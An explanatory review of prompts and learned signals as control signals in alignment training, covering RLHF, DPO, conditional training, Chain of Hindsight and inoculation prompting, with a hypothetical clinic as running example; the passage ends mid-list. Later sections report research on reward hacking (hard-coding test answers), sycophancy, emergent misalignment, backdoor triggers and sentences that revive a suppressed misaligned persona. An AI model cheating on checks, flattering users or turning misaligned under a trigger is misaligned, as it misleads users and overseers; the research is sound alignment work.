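# Natural-language prompts as control signals for aligning language models, and where they stop scaling

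## What a control signal is and what it does in training

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which leaves it good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore add further rounds of training, called post-training, partly to teach the model which of many possible answers people prefer.

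A control signal is anything that someone attaches to a model's input, or switches on in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to select one kind of response over another. One type is the written prompt, which consists of ordinary words composed by a person or another model, such as "A good conversation is" placed before a reply. Other signals consist of learned numbers that need not match any words.

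Written prompts are appealing because anyone can read and change them, but somebody must already know what the preference is and be able to describe it. Xue, Wang and Ji (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, argued that this makes hand-written prompts hard to scale to complicated data. The prompt becomes complex when the data contain several preferences, and only an expert can write one for a field such as clinical medicine. Their experiments used one good signal and one bad signal on two general datasets, so they did not test this claim. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 provide more direct evidence on it.

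### Preference data, and a clinic that collects some

Suppose a clinic wants a chat assistant for its patients and asks its nurses to judge draft replies. The nurses want replies that are short, use plain words, name the relevant guideline, and refer emergencies to emergency care. A patient writes that her chest has felt tight since breakfast and her left arm now aches. One draft reads: "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now. Our chest-pain guideline treats these signs as an emergency." The other reads: "Retrosternal discomfort with radiation to the arm has a broad differential, from muscular strain and reflux to cardiac ischaemia. A symptom diary is often informative. Please book a routine appointment so that a clinician can assess you." The nurses pick the first draft.

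That choice is preference data, meaning responses that people have compared in pairs or scored one by one. In the usual notation, x is the patient's message, y_w the winning reply and y_l the losing one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, has 161,000 training conversations, each with two candidate replies. Comparison is the common practice, according to Lambert, and collectors often throw away detail. One early project let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred a reply, then reduced the marks to a win or loss before training.

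The stored record also omits the reasons for the choice. The nurses' first reply beat the second on all four counts, but the record holds only the message, the two replies and the winner. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes pairwise comparison in general for capturing neither why a rater preferred an answer nor how much.

### Why standard training settles on one preference

The best-known way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Trainers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single number r(x, y), so that the numbers predict the raters' choices:

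P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Trainers then adjust the language model, written π, to earn high reward without moving far from its starting point π_ref. A coefficient β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model and minimises a loss on the pairs themselves:

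−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Both methods aim at the same ideal model:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The reward depends only on the message and the reply, so it cannot account for which preference the user has in mind. It also loses detail. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a reply that is "redundant but correct" and one that is compact but full of typos may both receive a reward of 0.8.

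When raters disagree, the formula amplifies the majority's preference beyond its share of the raters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out the case of two rival replies. If a share p of raters prefers the first, and the starting model produces both equally often, the ideal model favours the first by odds of (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. Trainers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of a clinic's nurses prefer the shorter of the two replies and β is 0.1, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the ideal model gives the shorter reply 99.9999% of the time.

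Whether leaning toward the majority is a fault depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters of HH-RLHF disagree 37% of the time, that researchers attribute much of this to random error, and that leaning toward the majority then reduces the noise in the data. It does harm when raters fall into groups with different preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated this case with 60 artificial raters in three groups: one liked replies of 20 to 35 words, another liked 60 to 90, and the third wanted technical, formal text of 40 to 60. Each group was 80% to 85% consistent with itself. No single length pleases all three, so it would be a mistake to treat their disagreement as noise. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods still treat such disagreement that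 way.

A single training run can, however, teach more than one preference if the message x indicates which one applies, because the reward depends on x. If patients sometimes write "explain this fully", and nurses reward long replies to those messages, one reward model can learn both habits. Standard training cannot separate preferences that leave no trace in the input. Xue and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a model trained on data that favour detail will find it hard to be concise. That seems too strong for current assistants, which learn to follow instructions before preference training and will usually shorten a reply on request.

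The qualification also suggests a remedy, which is to put the preference in the input. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still uses reinforcement learning, but places a numerical weight for each objective in front of the message. It calls the model's resulting ability to vary its behavior on demand "controllability" and reserves "alignment" for training toward one fixed preference.

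### Conditional training

Conditional training also puts the preference into the input, but drops the reward from the objective. It trains a model to predict each response given a signal that says what kind of response it is. Write c_w for the signal attached to the better reply, c_l for the signal attached to the worse one, and M(y | x, c) for the probability the model gives to reply y after seeing message x and signal c. The loss, summed over all the pairs in the data, is

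L = −Σ [ log M(y_l | x, c_l) + log M(y_w | x, c_w) ]

Conditional training uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, with a label added. Each training step makes the ambulance reply more probable after the good signal and the symptom-diary reply more probable after the bad one. The model therefore learns to produce both good and bad replies and which signal each kind follows. DPO instead pushes down the probability of the losing reply.

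At inference, when patients are using the assistant, the clinic attaches c_w to every message and samples a reply from M(y | x, c_w). It uses c_l only during training.

Luo and colleagues give the model that this kind of training approaches:

M(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(c | x, y)

The signal reweights the starting model's replies by how likely each was to earn that label. With the 80/20 split, a model given the "good" signal produces the majority's reply 80% of the time, whereas RLHF would make it do so almost always. The signal therefore preserves more of the minority's preference, but it is also a weaker filter, since one in five replies under "good" is one that most raters rejected.

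Two signals therefore do not solve the problem for a clinic whose nurses disagree, because "good" still pools everyone's votes. To let a patient choose between brief and thorough replies, the trainers need a signal for each and need to know which replies should get which signal. Xue and colleagues say the method supports more than two signals in principle, but they used two to allow a comparison with DPO.

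Unlike DPO, conditional training can use replies that have a score but no second reply to compare them with. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) put a "good" token before each sentence or line whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. Quark, a 2022 method, uses a different token for each band of scores.

What does a trainer gain by keeping the bad replies at all? Control, on present evidence, more than quality. Luo and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters on its own maths answers, correct and incorrect, each labelled with a written critique. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8%. Training on the correct answers alone, with no labels, reached 30.4%. (A later stage, in which the model practised under favourable critiques and received fresh ones, closed the gap with reinforcement learning.)

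### The same sentence as a label and as an instruction

A sentence such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning" can serve as a training label or as an instruction. When it labels thousands of responses during training, the model learns from them what the sentence means. If it is used only as an instruction, the model first sees it after training and has to rely on meanings it has already learned.

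The gap between these uses can be very wide. Luo and colleagues tested their critique-trained model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with different critiques placed before the question. It solved 68.5% of the problems with the favourable critique and 17.1% with "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused. Unclear and disorganized." They also gave these critiques to the finished instruction-following version of the base model, telling it to expect such a critique of its answer, and its accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the finished model had a different training history and was not explicitly asked for a bad answer, which might well have changed its accuracy more.

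Another critique in the same test called the answer "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code." Under this label, 74.3% of answers contained code, up from 22.7% under the favourable critique, as the wording would suggest. But accuracy fell to 53.9%, even though the label included the word "correct". The answers with needless code in the training data were probably weaker in other ways too, and the model learned to associate the label with whatever those answers had in common. The clinic would face the same problem if its short replies also tended to be brusque.

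Training data can even give meaning to words that had no relevant meaning before. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob.", and it learned both associations. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were half Spanish and half French. With no labels, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half was labelled "You always speak in Spanish" in training, the model associated Spanish with the label and answered in French without it.

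However, the wording of a label still matters. In another of their experiments, the training data was code with hidden flaws, and the aim was again to tie an unwanted habit to a label. A label that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similarly worded placebo with no mention of errors did not. A written label therefore gets its meaning from both its words and the training data, and works best when the two agree.

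Released products use trained phrases like this. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes three levels of reasoning effort. A developer selects one in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation, by writing, for example, "Reasoning: low". The phrase reads like an instruction, but it works because OpenAI trained the models to respond to it.

### Three forms of signal

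The clinic can label its pair of replies in any of three forms, with soft prompts and LoRA as two versions of the last.

| Form of signal | With the ambulance reply | With the symptom-diary reply | Who supplies the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | "A short, plain reply that names the guideline and refers the emergency is" | "A long, technical reply that misses the emergency is" | The writer, through words the model knows; the data then adjust it |
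| Control token | A new token named "good" | A new token named "bad" | The nurses, through their choices |
| Soft prompt | One short run of learned vectors | A second run of learned vectors | The nurses, through their choices |
| LoRA weights | One small addition to the weights, switched on | A second addition, switched on | The nurses, through their choices |

During conditional training, the wording of a written prompt stays fixed and only the model's weights change. Chain of Hindsight, a method from 2023, works this way.

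A control token is an added vocabulary item or learned vector that stands for a preference or a score. The model has not seen it in earlier training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* reports a notable drop in capability and alignment over the first 100 million tokens of training after control tokens are added to an existing model. Trainers usually adjust the token and the model together, and Xue and colleagues suspect that the token is learned poorly this way because it is so small.

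A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors placed in the input where words would otherwise go. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small trainable addition to a model's weights, which a developer can switch on or off like a signal. Unlike a soft prompt, it takes up none of the model's limited input space. Trainers can fit either one to a frozen model, whose own weights stay fixed. MEET, the method of Xue and colleagues, begins with that step and then trains the model and signal together. Its soft prompts started from the vectors for "good" and "bad", so learned signals can still involve words.

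For the clinic, the form of the signal determines who has to understand the preference. To write the prompt in the table, the author must have noticed all four of the nurses' wishes. The learned signals require only the nurses' choices, but nobody can read the signals afterwards to check whether they capture the four wishes or an accidental pattern in the data.

A developer can also replace a long prompt with a shorter signal through self-distillation, which trains a model given the short signal to match its own output under the long prompt. The clinic could write two pages of instructions, have the model answer patients' questions with those pages in its prompt, and then train the same model to give the same answers after a single token. The clinic would still have to write the two pages, but would not have to include them in the prompt for every patient.

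## Labelling training responses with written descriptions

Developers have added written labels to training responses for two opposite purposes. Some label responses as good or bad, then ask for the good kind when the model is used. Others label responses that show an unwanted habit, then leave the label out after training, hoping the model will no longer show the habit. Both approaches depend on the words in the labels already having a meaning for the model.

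### Chain of Hindsight

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) took the first approach in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*. Ordinary conditional training shows the model one labelled reply at a time. Chain of Hindsight puts several replies to the same message into one text, so the worse reply is in the model's context while it learns to predict the better one. This is meant to help the model learn from the contrast.

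To build a training text, the trainers draw one or more replies to a message, sort them by their ratings, and insert a template sentence before each. For summaries the templates include "a bad summary is:" and "a good summary is:". The raters wrote no comments of their own, so the sentences only restate their ratings. The clinic's pair of replies would give this sequence, shortened here, with the inserted sentences in bold:

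> My chest has felt tight since breakfast and my left arm aches. **a bad answer is:** Retrosternal discomfort with radiation to the arm has a broad differential … **a good answer is:** This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now. …

The model reads the whole sequence, but training ignores its predictions of the bold words. If the tokens are x₁ to xₙ, and mᵢ is 0 for a token in an inserted sentence and 1 for a token in a reply, training maximises

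Σᵢ mᵢ · log M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Without this mask, the model would also learn to write "a bad answer is:" in the middle of its replies. The paper's formula counts every reply in the sequence, but its description of training averages the loss over the last reply only. It is therefore unclear whether the model is also trained on the earlier replies or whether they serve only as context.

Two replies to the same message often share most of their text, so a model could predict the second largely by copying the first. To discourage this, the trainers hide a random 0% to 15% of the earlier tokens. They also mix in ordinary pretraining text, so that the model does not overfit to a narrow set of rated replies. With F for the feedback texts, P for the pretraining text and λ for the weight on the latter, the full objective to maximise is

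E_F[log p(x)] + λ · E_P[log p(x)]

The conference version of *Chain of Hindsight* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) lowered the hidden share to 0–5% and set λ to 1.5.

At inference, the clinic would add "a good answer is:" after each patient's message and let the model continue, without including a bad reply first. This format also occurs in training, because the number of replies in a training text varies at random and is sometimes one.

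### How well the sentences worked

The main test used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. Fifteen hired labellers compared summaries from GPT-J trained with Chain of Hindsight against summaries from the same model trained by RLHF. On average across accuracy, coherence and coverage, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.9% of comparisons and RLHF in 30.1%, and called the rest ties. Most of the lead came from coherence (55.9% against 23.6%), and the gap was much smaller on accuracy (38.7% against 31.8%).

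The conference version reports 75 labellers and almost the same average, 45.3% against 30.8%. Its accuracy figures and all its tie rates match the earlier ones to the decimal, so it is unclear how independent the second evaluation was. On dialogues, labellers preferred Chain of Hindsight by 36.9% to 23.4%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version with only binary good-or-bad feedback, and the sentence labels gave a small gain over it. The binary version still beat RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1%. When labellers compared it directly with the full method, they called 74.3% of the pairs ties, preferred the sentence version in 15.1% and the binary version in 10.6%. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 14.1% and 11.6%.) The binary labels were apparently the words "good" and "bad", so the experiment did not compare words with new tokens that start without a meaning.

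The sentences also added little information to the ratings. A template such as "you are a respectful and unbiased assistant" could precede any preferred dialogue, including one that raters preferred for its accuracy. A clinic could not use these templates to tell the model that its nurses like short replies. Chain of Hindsight shows that a model can learn from ratings written as sentences, but it hardly tests whether describing a specific preference works better than a plain "good".

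Showing replies together seems to have mattered more. Against a model trained on one labelled reply at a time, Chain of Hindsight won 42.3% of summary comparisons and lost 29.6%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with small models and better with larger ones. Small models may interpret the descriptions less well, or larger models may make better use of long training texts.

The descriptions also worked as instructions after training. When the experimenters asked for "a better and more accurate summary", the Chain of Hindsight model's second and third attempts scored higher on overlap with a reference summary, while the RLHF model's later attempts did not improve.

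### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

A trainer can also leave out the verdict and change the request. If the clinic asks for a short reply and the model writes a long one, the trainer can replace "answer briefly" with "answer at length" and train on the same reply, which now follows the instruction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used this approach in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023). Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method in reinforcement learning, relabels failed attempts in a similar way.

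Liu and colleagues regard the method as a Chain of Hindsight with a single reply, though its training combines three losses. Relabelling uses responses that a trainer would otherwise discard, but a person or program has to recognise what each response did and describe it. That is easy for length or a wrong sum, and much harder for a reply that nurses disliked without saying why.

### Inoculation prompting

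If most of the clinic's short replies are brusque, filtering out the brusque ones would leave few short replies to learn from. With inoculation prompting, the clinic would instead put "You are brusque with patients" before the training replies, then run the finished assistant without that sentence. The aim is for training to tie the brusque tone to the sentence and make brevity the model's normal behaviour.

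Two groups described the technique in October 2025. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the sentence described the capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The Spanish label also weakened the capitals somewhat in GPT-4.1, but not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

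They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training sharply reduced this wider misbehaviour on three datasets, one of which contained only harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The inoculated models still showed the narrow habit in their training data, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the label described malice without any reference to code.

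Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, focused on preserving useful skills. In one experiment, they trained a base model (one without instruction training) on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. The resulting models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more than the original model. The training solutions were all cheats, but they still taught the models Python syntax and how to follow a request.

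Three other experiments gave broadly similar results. The unwanted habits were rating restaurant reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, and writing rude replies on Reddit.

### Why a description weakens the habit

Training changes a model most where its predictions fit the data badly. Suppose the training examples are in capitalised Spanish. If the label "You always speak in Spanish" already makes Spanish likely, there is little left to correct, so training does less to make Spanish more likely under other prompts. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them more generally. Tan and colleagues tracked this during training with the Spanish label. Under a neutral prompt, the probability of capitalised English answers rose quickly, while that of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off.

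If this explanation is right, a sentence should work better the more strongly it produces the habit before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this on many candidate sentences and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, which used the base model in the programming experiment, none of the candidate sentences made the model cheat before training, yet the sentences about cheating still worked as inoculation. The explanation is therefore incomplete, though the model may have learned to understand the sentences during training.

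A sentence can also work through a meaning the model learned recently. After Tan and colleagues had trained a model on the Alice and Bob labels, "You are Bob." inoculated it against Spanish about as well as a plain description did, but "You are Alice." worked much less well against capitals.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary prompt, repeated on every training example, can tie what the model learns to that prompt. When the prompt is removed, both wanted and unwanted traits weaken. Some of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next reduced this problem.

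However, removing the instructions at test time cannot explain the whole effect. In the programming experiment, irrelevant instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" were also removed at test time, but they worked much worse than instructions to cheat.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the maths experiment, Wichers and colleagues reduced agreement with wrong answers by adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the sentence much less effective. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" reduced rudeness, but asking for one that would trigger a moderation system did not. A person could hardly predict these differences by reading the sentences.

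### How the habit comes back

An inoculated model still learns the unwanted habit. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen models on five kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" label. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the label was restored.

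This follows from conditional training, because the model learned to misbehave when it saw the label. Harmless sentences can have the same effect, which is more worrying. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misbehaviour in models inoculated while training on insecure code. For the conference version of their paper, they softened the title's claim from inoculation "can suppress" traits to "can reduce trait expression".

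In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found more prompts that trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 models that had learned insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" label also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

One of their tests hid 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a special format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, a model fine-tuned on these data answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Putting the sentence back in the prompt then raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the 31% without inoculation. Using "When roleplaying, be funny!" instead produced rates from 0% to 90%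 across runs, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. A different inoculation sentence suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar sentences revived it.

The model's internal state predicts these triggers better than similarity in wording does. Kwon and colleagues recorded that state just before each reply and compared it with the average state during inoculated training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the state's similarity to that average had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For a habit of writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations do not prove that the internal state causes the relapse, but they suggest that a developer cannot find the dangerous prompts just by looking for sentences that resemble the label.

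### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The largest reported success comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), which studied models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

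One likely reason inoculation held up better in reinforcement learning is that the model trains on responses it wrote itself, under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with ordinary fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, the exact training prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment, though a similar test with Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit.

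Including written reasoning in the training responses may also help. With the exact training prompt, another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training without reasoning, and 3.1% of the time when the training responses included reasoning about why a wrong answer was wanted. Such reasoning works as a longer version of the label. The kind of misbehaviour probably matters too. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the prompt breaks a link the model has already learned between cheating and being a bad character. That link may be weaker for cheating on a test than for adopting a Nazi persona.

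Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning themselves, so these explanations remain provisional, but they fit another result. MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished responses, added a prompt permitting the cheating, and fine-tuned a model on them. Misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

An inoculation prompt can prevent broader misalignment without preventing the cheating itself. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that the prompt can also make cheating worse during training, because a model that has permission to cheat may explore more ways of doing so. One way to address this is recontextualization, which combines inoculation with relabelling. The model writes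 its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under one that permits it.

### Containing the habit

Part of the problem may be that every training example carries the label, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled only the examples that might contain the unwanted trait. In their main tests, 5% of the examples were clean. The researchers gave these varied, ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait appeared less in ordinary conversation than under standard inoculation in all six test cases, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average.

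For the clinic, this would mean finding a few short, polite replies and showing them often. It should choose them cautiously, because Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that mistaking flawed examples for clean ones increased leakage substantially, while needlessly labelling a clean example did little harm. Even so, a user who asks for the unwanted trait can still get it.

Two groups tried to close this gap by replacing the sentence with a signal that users cannot type. Riché and colleagues first trained a LoRA to produce the unwanted trait, kept it active while a second LoRA learned the task, and then deployed only the second. In the basic version, far fewer harmless prompts brought back the unwanted trait than under inoculation prompting, but the models also kept less of the wanted trait on average.

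The method also works when no sentence can reliably make the model produce the unwanted trait. The paper tests three such models: one that could not write in a certain cipher, one that refused to produce hate speech, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods on these models, and the LoRA versions were among the best in all three cases. Over all nine of the paper's test cases, however, the uncertainty is too large to say how much better the LoRA versions are.

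Africa and Holmes used a new token instead of an English label. They trained it on about a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the trait, used it as the label, and removed it before deployment. In the main tests where the comparison was informative, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in models trained with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, but at most 8% of the time in models trained with the new token. One of the three models, OLMo, kept the wanted trait less often with the token, in 15% to 49% of answers, against about 50% with the English label. Attackers with access to the weights could also recover much of the unwanted behaviour in two of the models. The approach failed for harassment and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

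### What the trainer has to know

A written label takes little work to create because the model has already learned most of its meaning. The trainer can mark thousands of examples with one sentence and doesn't have to train a signal first. However, the trainer must know what the unwanted trait is before training starts, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

The description can sometimes be vague. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on data with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. A label mentioning "an unusual token" gave good protection without naming the trigger or marking which examples contained it. A label that mentioned only unusual behaviour was much less effective, so the trainers still needed to know that a trigger existed.

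Trainers may need less foresight with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning. Alex Mallen, a co-author of Wichers et al., notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's experiments, where the model trained on its own responses. The fine-tuning experiments needed specific prompts, so the trainer had to know how the model would cheat.

Naming a fault also does not teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on maths questions in which the user states a wrong answer. A good reply rejects that answer and gives the right one, which inoculated models rarely did. Similarly, a clinic that labels replies as brusque would still need examples of kind ones. If it has not noticed that its short replies are brusque, it cannot write the label until it has a way to find out what its nurses' choices contain.

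## Finding out what the prompt should say

The need to know a preference before describing it is central to the case that Xue and colleagues made against hand-written prompts. The argument takes up two sentences of their paper and has three premises:

1. The author of a prompt has to know beforehand what the preference data reward.
2. The prompt becomes complex when the data contain several preferences.
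3. In fields such as clinical medicine, only an expert knows what to write.

They support only the third premise, and only by citing a paper on how much clinical knowledge language models already have. A reader could reply that the model could therefore supply the medical knowledge itself.

The first premise holds for some prompts and fails for others. A trainer who labels training replies "good" and "bad" only needs to know which one was preferred. Whoever writes the prompt needs to know more if it has to work without such training, or if people will read it to find out what the model has learned.

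### What "good" leaves out

An observation about length in the same paper shows how much the word "good" can hide in a label. Xue and colleagues labeled the winning reply "A good conversation is" in the HH-RLHF dialogues and "A good summary is" in a set of Reddit summaries that people had compared in pairs. They also trained models with DPO, which uses no such label, and noticed that these models wrote longer answers.

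A reward model compared the DPO model's longer answers with those of a Chain of Hindsight model, which had trained on the "good" and "bad" labels. The DPO model won 48.4% of comparisons and lost 39.6% on dialogues, but won 46.0% and lost 50.0% on summaries. Xue and colleagues say the results differ because the dialogue data favour long answers and the summary data do not.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. Xue and colleagues give examples of long summaries but no average lengths, and the long summaries also contained whole copied passages and invented details, so length was not their only fault. They leave open whether DPO itself favours long answers.

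Someone still had to know that a summary should be short. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge and told it that a good summary is "both precise and concise". For dialogues, they told it to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, but to ignore length. The training labels contained none of this. The Chain of Hindsight model mostly wrote short summaries anyway, because it had learned from short ones. But a person could not tell from the summary and dialogue labels that they stood for different preferences, and a model without that training would not learn from "A good summary is" how short to be.

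Length is only one of the preferences that a "good" label can hide. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets and held length constant. In HH-RLHF, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win, and so were replies that went along with violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, replies that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win, and the winning alternative was often unsafe. Reddit users liked jokes, but HH-RLHF raters did not. A developer who pooled these datasets under one "good" label would teach the model contradictory lessons about refusals and jokes.

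### Asking experts to write it down

The most direct way to learn what experts want is to ask them. OpenAI had physicians write the marking criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medical models, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply should include or avoid. For the patient with the tight chest, one criterion might add points for telling her to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for offering her a routine appointment.

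Most of these criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of them to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Physicians had written 85% of these for one specific conversation each, and the rest came from a short list that HealthBench uses across many conversations.

A prompt may not need to contain all of this, because instructions for writing a reply can leave out details that the criteria for marking it must spell out. If it did, the third premise would clearly be right. The clinic's prompt can say "refer emergencies to emergency care" without explaining that a tight chest and an aching arm may mean a heart attack, because a capable model knows that. A much shorter list may therefore be enough. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) marks every conversation against the same 102 criteria, and those on safety and urgency are based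 on clinicians' rules. Adding a new scenario requires no further work from physicians. Both benchmarks use their criteria for grading, so neither shows how many of them a prompt would need.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, suggests that experts remain useful for defining good work even when the model is very good at medicine. It has 525 cases taken from clinicians' queries, each with its own physician-written criteria, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Three or more physicians reviewed every case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and OpenAI reported that its model outperformed physicians on them, according to Becker's Physician Leadership in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

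The successor also adjusts its scores for reply length, because length can influence automated grading. Even with thousands of written criteria, the results evidently still reflected an unwritten preference for length.

Written criteria also leave room for disagreement. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709, where 1 is perfect, and that physicians agreed with each other about as much. Physicians often reached different verdicts on the same criterion and reply, and a prompt made of such criteria would be open to the same disagreement.

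For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote down what a sound answer to each question must contain before anyone stated a preference. For questions without a checkable answer, a model then scored candidate answers against that text. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores, had annotators check every pair, and kept only the pairs on which the annotators agreed with the scores. A developer who works in this order doesn't have to guess which criteria the data reflect, because the criteria were written first and used to build the data. The clinic could do the same if its nurses could list their four wishes at the start.

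People may find it easier to choose between outputs than to explain what they want. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that annotators who picked the better of two outputs recovered the known differences in quality more reliably than annotators who scored outputs against an expert's criteria. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes rather than 4.73. But the better outputs tended to be longer. If being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Choices are therefore quick to collect, but someone still has to find out what the annotators based them on.

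### Extracting principles from choices

A language model can help with that. In constitutional AI, developers give a model a list of written principles, called a constitution, and have it judge replies by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start from the judgements and look for the list c that best reproduces them, with at most n principles:

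maximise agreement( p_o , p_M(c) ) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the raters' original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a model M makes when it follows the list. The search has five steps:

1. A model sees one pair of replies and the rater's choice, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it, such as "Select the response that is more concise".
2. A clustering program groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
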